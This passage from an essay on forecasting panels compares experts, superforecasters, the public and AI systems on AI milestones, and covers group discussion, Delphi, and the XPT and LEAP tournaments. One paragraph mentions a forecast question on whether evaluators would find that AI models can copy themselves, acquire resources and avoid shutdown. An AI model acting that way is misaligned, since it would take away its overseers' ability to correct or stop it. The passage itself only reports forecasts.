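An organiser can limit this risk by dividing the panel into several groups that do not communicate. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tried this with 5,180 people at a live event. Everyone first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, including the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute each to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight alone again.

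The researchers had complete data from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave 49% less error than averaging the initial answers of all 1,400 people. But with only one or two groups, the agreed answers were no better than an average of the same people's initial answers. Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but moved different groups' answers further apart, so the groups' errors could partly cancel.

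People's final individual answers were even better. Averaging final answers from people in different groups produced 26% less error, on average, than averaging the same number of answers from people who had talked to each other. Answering a second time explains little of the improvement, since answers to questions that nobody discussed improved by less than 3%.

The groups also did better than seven simple rules applied to the initial answers, including taking the median and following the most confident member. In a follow-up laboratory study with 100 people, participants rated sharing arguments as contributing most to their decisions, with an average of 7.7 out of 10. They rated following whoever sounded most confident in the debate at 6 to 7. These ratings are self-reported, so they may overstate the role of argument.

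Some of the benefit probably came from people who knew roughly how tall the Eiffel Tower is, whereas nobody on an AI panel knows when AGI will arrive. But separating the groups should help on any question, because four mixed groups of ten can make four different mistakes, while one group of 40 that reaches a consensus can make only one.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is an older attempt to get the benefits of discussion without letting anyone dominate. Dalkey and Helmer described it in 1963. It usually works as follows:

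1. A facilitator asks each panellist for a forecast in private.
2. She sends everyone a summary of the answers without names. In some versions, people with extreme forecasts also have to explain them, and she includes their reasons.
3. Panellists revise their forecasts.
4. She repeats the process until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is over.

Petropoulos and colleagues cite Rowe and Wright (2001), who concluded that Delphi groups can forecast more accurately than groups using unstructured methods. Petropoulos and colleagues describe the evidence on ordinary discussion groups as mixed. Delphi's anonymity protects against groupthink and dominant personalities, but extra rounds cost money and give people more chances to drop out.

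The Zurich experiment and the groups that exchanged numbers online both used methods close to Delphi without the explanations, so their results are evidence about Delphi, though not very encouraging. Exchanging numbers improved the mean in 61% of cases in the older experiments that Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát reanalysed, but in only 45% of cases in their own. Panels that exchange reasons might do better, because people can use the reasons to judge which forecasts deserve more weight.

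*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, a laboratory test of one version of Delphi, found that participants influenced each other substantially even when they were anonymous and saw little information. Participants who had admitted to being undecided did most of the learning. The groups' accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. If AI researchers share a confident mistake, the least confident generalists will probably adopt it first.

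Some organisers prefer a meeting, as in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), where experts try to agree on one probability distribution. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* notes that agreement avoids an aggregate that some experts reject. But when the experts cannot agree, the analyst has to keep their distributions separate or combine them with a formula.

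### Teams that forecast real events

In IARPA's forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams, where they could share information and debate their reasons. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that teamwork improved accuracy. This experiment is more relevant to AI panels than a one-minute conversation about the Eiffel Tower, because the volunteers could research each question and update their forecasts as news came in.

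The result does not settle whether a panel should discuss its forecasts before an organiser combines them. A volunteer who can see her teammates' forecasts can improve her own score by moving towards their average, as the Zurich students improved individually while their groups did not. The organiser needs to know whether the combined forecast of people who worked in teams is more accurate than that of the same number of people who worked alone.

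*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested groups of three AI agents on 202 questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament, before and after they deliberated. When the three agents used different models and had the same information, deliberation improved their accuracy by about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. This fits the view that discussion is more useful among people who think differently, but the gain was small and language models may not argue or defer as people do.

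### Who should have influence on a mixed panel

None of these experiments with people varied the number of experts in a group. The participants were students, online workers, audience members and volunteer forecasters. Any conclusion about mixed panels is therefore an inference. The results suggest that discussion should improve forecasts when the most influential members are also the most accurate, and make them worse when influence comes from status, confidence or talking a lot.

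Experts will probably have more influence than non-experts on most AI panels, and often they should. An engineer who explains why a published test score is misleading can correct everyone's forecast. But she may have just as much influence when the group forecasts AI in 2050, even though she may know no more about that than the others. Academic rank did not predict accuracy among DellaVigna and Pope's experts, so deferring to the most senior researcher is a poor rule.

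Confidence is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that the people who revised least were more accurate, but *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that seeing how confident others are may worsen people's own predictions. Superforecasters may be at a disadvantage in a mixed panel if they have learned to express doubt and the specialists have not.

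Anonymous feedback prevents a famous name from swaying the group, but it also hides who has worked on the subject. An organiser could replace each commenter's name with their field and past forecasting score, and test these labels by showing them to randomly chosen groups. The literature lacks an experiment that does this while also varying the proportion of experts and collecting forecasts before and after discussion.

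### Arguments about AI risk

Exchanging views can bring opposed groups closer together. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which social influence made politically biased groups more accurate and less polarised. Disagreements about the dangers of AI have been much harder to reduce.

In the XPT, superforecasters and experts had months to persuade each other, with prizes for useful explanations. The table shows their final median forecasts for 2100. The figures for all causes come from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with FRI's research director, and the figures for AI come from FRI's report on the tournament. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

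| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts in the last two rows are the AI specialists. Even after hearing the superforecasters' arguments, they put the probability of human extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The gap may have remained because participants did not engage seriously with each other. Critics of the tournament raised this objection, and FRI tested it in a smaller project.

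Rosenberg and colleagues at FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. FRI chose 22 people with strongly opposed views on the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The concerned group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The groups converged very little, although participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, according to Karger, understood each other's arguments by the end.

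The project also looked for short-term events that might settle the argument. Participants forecast developments up to 2030 and said how each outcome would change their view of the risk. The researchers then calculated how much learning the answer to each question could be expected to narrow the 25-point gap between the groups. For the best question, the expected reduction was only about one percentage point.

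One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. If their probabilities were consistent, a "no" would have lowered their estimate only to about 0.09%. Because they expected a "no", the question was unlikely to bring them much closer to the concerned group.

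Still, the discussions showed that the groups disagreed less about AI's capabilities than one might expect. The project defined powerful AI as systems that exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that such systems would exist by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next 1,000 years AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the death of half of humanity together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous, which the extinction forecasts for 2100 alone would not have shown.

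These projects provide good evidence that long discussion may not produce agreement about AI risk. They provide almost no evidence about which group is more accurate, because nobody can yet score the forecasts. Groups can also converge without becoming more accurate, as the Zurich students did. FRI chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so a panel with more moderate views might converge more. People who cannot agree about extinction may also still learn a lot from each other about shorter-term questions, such as next year's AI test scores.

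Persistent disagreement in a mixed panel has the advantage that members have not simply copied each other, but it also makes the panel's forecast depend heavily on the aggregation method. The arithmetic mean of the two groups' extinction forecasts, 25% and 0.1%, is about 12.6%, while their geometric mean is about 1.6%. The organiser's choice of formula therefore changes the panel's forecast about eightfold, far more than the months of argument did.

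## How each group has done on AI milestones

It is too early to know which side of the XPT was right about extinction by 2100, but by September 2025 FRI had scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Experts and superforecasters did about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

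The median of all the participants' forecasts, which pooled experts and superforecasters, was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast. A median of the experts alone would also have removed a lot of noise. FRI's summary compares the pooled median with individuals and simple algorithms but gives no figure for an expert-only median, so it doesn't show whether the superforecasters improved the experts' combined forecast.

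One of the two algorithms predicted that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. The pooled median may have been slightly better than the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast. FRI says this is because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. An organiser who pays for a panel should at least compare its forecasts with a trend line fitted to past data.

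### Four AI milestones

Experts had a clear advantage on AI questions. FRI reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four questions. Three were about language models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025.

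| Milestone | Domain experts | Superforecasters | 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Average of (1 − *p*)² | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The last column and the last row are illustrative calculations and do not come from FRI. They treat each milestone as a yes-or-no event that happened, so the Brier score is (1 − *p*)². A full assessment would use the whole range of scores and dates that participants thought possible.

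On these four questions, giving superforecasters half the weight raised the error about 19% above that of the experts alone. In the earlier condition for a 50/50 average, *k* was about 1.18 and *r* about 0.995. At that *r*, the superforecasters would have had to be almost exactly as accurate as the experts for the mixture to help. Their errors followed nearly the same pattern as the experts' but were larger, so the best weight for them would have been zero. Adding the experts to a panel of only superforecasters, however, would have cut its error by about 15%.

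Extremising would have reduced accuracy more than mixing. With *a* = 2, the mixture's average score worsens from 0.69 to 0.88, because the probabilities were already too low.

All four milestones were reached, so this list favours forecasters who tend to expect fast progress, and one who gave every claim about AI a 100% chance would have a perfect score. The resolved questions on climate technology provide some balance, because the more optimistic forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Averaging the two groups' medians would have given $4.00 and 0.46 million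 tonnes, both closer to the actual results than the experts' medians alone.

So on all six questions the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This helped them when a technology developed slowly and hurt them when it developed quickly, which may be why the two groups came out level overall. Adding superforecasters to an expert panel is then partly a bet that the experts are too excited about their own field. That bet would have paid off for hydrogen and lost for language models. (FRI also found no significant link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks.)

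### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP members began forecasting in mid-2025, after several of these surprises, and many of their forecasts already look too low. But most of the questions have not formally resolved, and the results depend more than one might expect on the resolution rules.

The clearest case is FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected the best model to score 75% by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. Superforecasters generally expected slightly less progress than experts across the panel's questions. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, a LEAP member, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more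 optimistic than most of the panel, and models passed that level a year early.

In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that developed FrontierMath, corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed five, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). If a recorded answer was wrong, a model that solved the problem would have lost a point, so the corrections alone may have raised scores. They cannot explain the 40% at the end of 2025, which came before them, but anyone who compares the 94% with a forecast from 2025 is probably comparing scores on two slightly different tests.

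LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI models on difficult programming tasks. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. His own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, which he says was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public.

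The two outcomes may refer to different problems, since the test's set of questions changes over time and GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025. FRI says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or more even if models do worse on later sets. The best score on any set therefore seems to count, which makes high outcomes more likely, because one easy set is enough to produce one.

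The problem sets are also small. A reader commented below FRI's post that the hard section had 15 problems. The best models had solved one each when FRI wrote the question, and GPT-5.2 solved five. If the 15 are a random sample of similar problems, five successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 58%. Todd's 53% would be eight of the 15. The experts' forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was too low on either figure, but only by three or six problems.

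The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has published all three groups' medians for some other questions. The evaluator METR measures a model's "80% time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The first two rows below come from FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The third is about ForecastBench, FRI's test of AI systems' forecasting, and comes from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

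| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| First 80% time horizon of at least 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the first two questions opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result passed the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two groups' medians, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had predicted 6 hours and thinks he is on track.

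Superforecasters were the most optimistic group on all three questions, so they do not always expect less of AI than experts do. The public was the most pessimistic. To check whether the public's slower forecasts came from people who made little effort or misunderstood the questions, FRI compared members of the public who had good records in its other studies with those who had bad ones. Neither set systematically expected more progress.

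If the time horizon rises any further in the last few months of 2026, giving weight to the public's forecast will have made the experts' forecast less accurate. On FrontierMath, averaging the experts' 75% and the public's 50% gives 62.5%, which is further from the best score so far than the experts' forecast alone. A median of all LEAP forecasts pooled together would be even further off, because the public greatly outnumbers the experts.

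Mixing different kinds of expert would have changed little. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant. Groups that make similar forecasts also make similar errors, which weakens the case for Page's idea that neighbouring disciplines can correct one another, at least in LEAP's first three rounds.

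### Outcomes that depend on the rule

LEAP also asked what share of US work hours people would spend with help from generative AI. FRI told panellists that the share was 2% in 2024, based on a survey paper by economists. Todd reports that most members expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the figure turned out to be 5.7%, which looks like another underestimate. Under LEAP's rule, though, a future edition of the economists' study decides the outcome. A later version of the paper put the 2024 share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and FRI now uses the midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with that revised figure, AI use grew by about 40% when panellists expected it to double, so they overestimated growth even though their forecast for the 2025 share was too low.

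The rule also matters for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd thinks the solution is probably right but notes that validation could take several years.

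LEAP's question resolves "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute by the deadline that someone has found a solution. If people solve a problem with help from AI, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. A correct proof in 2026 could therefore still count as a "no" for 2027 if referees take too long to check it. Forecasters who said 7% would then get an excellent Brier score even though the problem had been solved.

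### Who underestimated most?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His assessment is informal. He chose which forecasts to include, judged his own alongside other people's, and did not apply one scoring rule to everyone. The results also support his earlier position, since he argued publicly in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, although he acknowledges that he also underestimated progress.

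His ranking agrees with the XPT, where superforecasters gave the four AI milestones less than half the probability that experts did. LEAP supports it less strongly. The public seems to have been the slowest group, but superforecasters were slightly ahead of experts on METR's time horizon. According to Todd, superforecasters also underestimated company revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the total was $100 billion by July.

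He gives two reasons for his errors. AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will expect a model scoring near zero to stay there. Specialists and generalists could both make these mistakes.

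### Forecasts that were about right or too high

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts by 421 people. The survey's organisers chose the questions in advance and reported every result, which makes it useful because forecasters' misses tend to get more attention than their hits. Most respondents came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

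| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
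| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

OpenAI's o3 model had raised the scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified to 24% and 71.7%, so the starting values were already out of date for many respondents. Even so, the respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that companies work hard to do well on SWE-bench Verified and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and does not know why scores fell short of the forecasts. The respondents also greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

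Their forecasts for Cybench and revenue were much too low. Some who underestimated Cybench had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skills. Many assumed revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew closer to fivefold.

These results look better for AI specialists than LEAP's, where the more eminent experts did worse on FrontierMath, but the survey's respondents were a self-selected group who mostly expected rapid progress, and progress in 2025 was rapid. They were also forecasting one year ahead, while most of the LEAP figures above run to later dates. The survey does not compare respondents who work in AI with those who don't, so it can't show whether the outsiders helped. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were very slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the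 difference was not significant.

The same respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did so. Many thought models would not be able to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of high risk by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, which respondents did not expect.

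FRI asked superforecasters and biology experts about the biological risks of language models in 2025, and Epoch AI says both groups drastically underestimated how much the models could help. These forecasts need knowledge of both biology and AI. A biologist knows how hard it is to make a pathogen but may not have tried the latest model. The most useful person to add to such a panel might be an AI engineer, despite not being an expert on pathogens.

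### One surprise or many?

Some experts think that the misses on AI milestones between 2022 and 2026 shouldn't each count as separate evidence against the forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author discussed the problem with FRI researchers. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so the misses may amount to "one big correlated failure", which even good forecasters will sometimes have.

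The earlier formula for averaging forecasts with correlated errors also gives the size of this effect. If *n* outcomes have the same variance and each pair has correlation *c*, they carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. Four questions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent questions, and a hundred are worth only 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for the XPT's four AI milestones, so 0.8 is just an example. But scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all improved as companies trained larger and better language models, and it would be odd for one of them to soar while the others stood still.

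The correlation strongly affects how much the XPT's results favour the experts. If the four milestones were independent, the chance of all four arriving would be about 1 in 500 using the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters'. The results would then favour the experts by a factor of 65. At the other extreme, suppose that AI winning olympiad gold by 2025 guaranteed the three high test scores. Then the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold medal, 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters, and the factor would fall below 4. An organiser who had no opinion about which group was better at forecasting AI should lean towards the experts after seeing this, but because the milestones are correlated, they count as something closer to one result than to four.

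The reply is less convincing when forecasters repeat a mistake. FRI ran the XPT in 2022. LEAP members forecast LiveCodeBench Pro scores in late 2025 and METR's time horizon in spring 2026, when they could already have read about the earlier surprises. Forecasters who learn from their errors should overestimate about as often as they underestimate. Astral Codex Ten says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they still gave only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

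Repeated misses are not fully independent, because several of LEAP's questions cover the same rapid progress of late 2025 and 2026. If three rounds of forecasts had a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 1.9 independent rounds, and two rounds could easily miss in the same direction by chance. Both blogs also collect failures, while Epoch AI's full list for 2025 includes hits and overestimates. The combined evidence for a lasting bias is suggestive, and stronger than the evidence from any single tournament.

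Forecasters seem to be learning. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The public's average barely changed. The gap between the experts and the superforecasters, who might be asked to correct them, fell by about half.

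If the bias is real, it may be because the habits that make superforecasters accurate elsewhere work badly on AI. They usually start from a base rate (how often similar things have happened) and then make small adjustments. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may work less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as scaling laws, although most forecasters who rely on big ideas do badly in other fields.

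The XPT gives this view some support, since the superforecasters predicted slower progress than the experts on all four AI milestones. But the experts' forecasts were also wrong, even though they knew about scaling laws. "Base rate" can also mean different things. Someone who asks how often a machine has won an olympiad medal will get zero, while someone who extends a line through recent test scores will expect rapid progress, and both are using historical data. Todd's halfway forecasts were wrong because he gave too much weight to an old trend, and some Cybench forecasters were wrong because they ignored the trend entirely. Choosing better historical data would have been enough to avoid these errors.

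A superforecaster who accepts this advice will start to extrapolate the same trends from the same data as the AI researchers. She will probably forecast AI better, but she will add less to an expert panel because her errors will be more like theirs.

### AI systems as panel members

AI systems are a new kind of forecaster that an organiser could add. In July 2026, FRI reported that the best of them were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. This tie does not quite settle LEAP's question in the table above, which requires a win, but it came well before 2028, the year superforecasters had predicted. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems also held five of the top ten places, including first, in a forecasting tournament on Metaculus in August 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, and he describes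 the tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than to stringent contests.

Good Judgment Inc., whose superforecasters provided the human baseline, rejects the claim of parity. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes several objections:

- The human scores date from a single exercise in July 2024. AI systems keep improving and answer different questions, so FRI has to adjust statistically for difficulty.
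- The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while they normally discuss and revise them.
- Many questions are about things like temperatures and share prices, for which good databases exist, and few resemble the problems that decision-makers bring to forecasters.
- The AI systems may be copying. When FRI showed prediction-market prices to an earlier model, GPT-4.5, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

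Some LEAP superforecasters had raised similar doubts when they forecast the milestone. One noted that FRI tests many systems every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but the frozen baseline is a real weakness. FRI plans a new round with superforecasters. Until then, it is fair to describe the leading systems as near parity on short-range general questions.

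The copying objection matters most for a mixed panel, because a system that reproduces the market price can be as accurate as the market and still add almost nothing to a panel that has seen the price. *Not So Fast* also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and cited market-based trackers in its written reasons. The superforecasters, by contrast, gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%, and the cut happened. One decision proves little, but it shows forecasters departing from the market price, which is what an organiser who already has that price wants from a new panel member.

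AI systems can gather information that people lack the time to collect. De Neufville describes one that read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files, and says that a system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. This could give a panel new evidence on questions with many obscure sources. He also thinks that AI systems' main advantage is that they ground every step in base rates and detailed analysis. If base rates lead superforecasters to err on AI questions, a system that calculates them more thoroughly may err in the same direction.

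So far that seems to have happened, since Astral Codex Ten includes AI forecasters among those who underestimated AI progress. Its author asked FRI's researchers whether telling a system to assume fast AI progress would produce a different view. They said the system just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies. An organiser could get the same result by adding a constant to existing forecasts.

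She can measure how different the systems' errors are by recording their forecasts of AI milestones alongside her experts' forecasts and calculating *k* and *r* as the questions resolve. She would have to record the forecasts in advance, because a model may have been trained on the results of past milestones, which would make it look more accurate and more independent of the human panel than it is.

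## Whether short-range results carry over to forecasts decades ahead

An organiser may have to wait decades to score her panel's AGI forecasts. Until then, she has to assume that people who forecast well over a few months or years will also forecast well over 25 or 50 years. The best evidence on that assumption comes from forecasts about nuclear weapons and national borders. Adding non-experts would have made the experts' forecasts about nuclear weapons worse and their forecasts about borders slightly better.

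### The sceptics' case

No panel has yet shown skill at forecasting AI decades ahead, and sceptics doubt that any panel can. They argue partly that forecasters who never learn their scores can't correct their habits and may care less about being accurate. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants who argued most strongly that AI is dangerous made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the XPT's long-range figures to opinion polls.

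Errors can also compound over time. Suppose AI's ability on some measure doubles every 8 months, but a forecaster thinks it doubles every 6. Her forecast will be too high by a factor of 1.4 after one year and by a factor of 32 after ten. Compounding matters less when she forecasts dates, because her error in years grows only in proportion to the wait. If AGI required 15 doublings, it would arrive in 10 years and she would expect it in 7.5. Her timeline could therefore be useful even if her forecast of AI's ability in ten years was too inaccurate to use.

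The most serious objection is that the causes of progress may change. A forecast for 2050 that assumes today's language models will keep improving with more computing power will be of little use if researchers replace those models with something else.

Tetlock used to be close to the sceptics. In a 2015 book, he saw no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", a passage Luke Muehlhauser quotes in his review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Tetlock now argues that predictability varies by subject. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares long-range forecasters to structural engineers, who can't say exactly when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how fast the risk rises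 with the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations.

Muehlhauser also describes unpublished figures from the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at saying which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. This gives organisers some reason to choose non-experts by their forecasting records when a panel has a longer horizon, although a year is still very short compared with most AGI timelines.

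### How laboratory tasks differ from AI timelines

Much of the evidence for averaging comes from experiments in which people estimate things like the number of candies in a jar. These tasks differ from forecasting AI timelines in several ways that affect both the case for mixed panels and the case for experts.

When experimenters know the answer to a question, they can immediately measure each group's accuracy and how similar their errors are. They can measure neither for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. This weakens both the case for choosing panel members by accuracy and the case for weighting members equally, but it weakens the first more because choosing by accuracy requires scores and equal weighting doesn't.

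Experimenters also ask many separate questions, so even a modest advantage shows up in the average score, whereas AGI will arrive at most once. Suppose the experts' and non-experts' aggregates are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging them cuts the mean squared error by 25%, but if the errors follow a bell curve, the mixed forecast is still further from the truth than the experts' forecast on about 41% of questions. Mixing would be the better choice overall, but it might not improve the forecast of one particular event. Relying on experts because their average score is better has the same limitation.

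AI methods will probably change a lot before 2050, unlike the number of candies in an estimation experiment, which stays the same. This mainly weakens the case for experts, since much of their knowledge is about current methods. Generalists' knowledge of how long earlier technologies took to mature may go out of date more slowly.

Laboratory participants, such as the students in Zurich who estimated the Swiss murder figure, also have no stake in the answer, while many AI researchers have a stake in how fast AI improves. This is another reason to add people with different interests to a panel. Choosing generalists doesn't guarantee different interests, because many people outside the field also have strong hopes or fears about AI.

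### Scoring old forecasts

Researchers could score forecasts that people made long ago instead of waiting 25 years for new ones to resolve. Muehlhauser tried this and concluded that he could learn little from the old forecasts. Many are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count, or one that could beat people at chess. Forecasts of AGI can be just as vague.

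Other old forecasts are clear, but reliable data to check them are hard to find. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so researchers can't distinguish a confident mistake from a cautious one. Researchers also usually lack a simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, such as a trend line or a poll of educated people from the time. Many forecasters had no reason to expect anyone to check their accuracy. Very few studies were designed to show why some forecasts were better than others, so even a large collection of scored predictions might not show whether outsiders helped.

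Muehlhauser identified a few earlier attempts to score large collections of forecasts, but found that they all had many of these problems. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a new attempt, which Mullins completed in 2018. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which often led to odd verdicts. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results. The study by Tetlock and colleagues avoids several of the problems because its forecasters gave probabilities for fairly precise events.

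### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Astral Codex Ten calls that study the "lone bright spot" in research on long-range forecasts. Tetlock collected the forecasts for the project behind *Expert Political Judgment*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave probabilities for the following 5, 10 and 25 years, so some of the forecasts could not be scored in full until 2022.

In both years, the forecasters judged whether each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the claim with at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997, they also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or an international border would move. Tetlock and colleagues left out countries like Iceland, where the answer was obvious. India and Pakistan became declared nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Borders changed in nine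 of the 40 cases.

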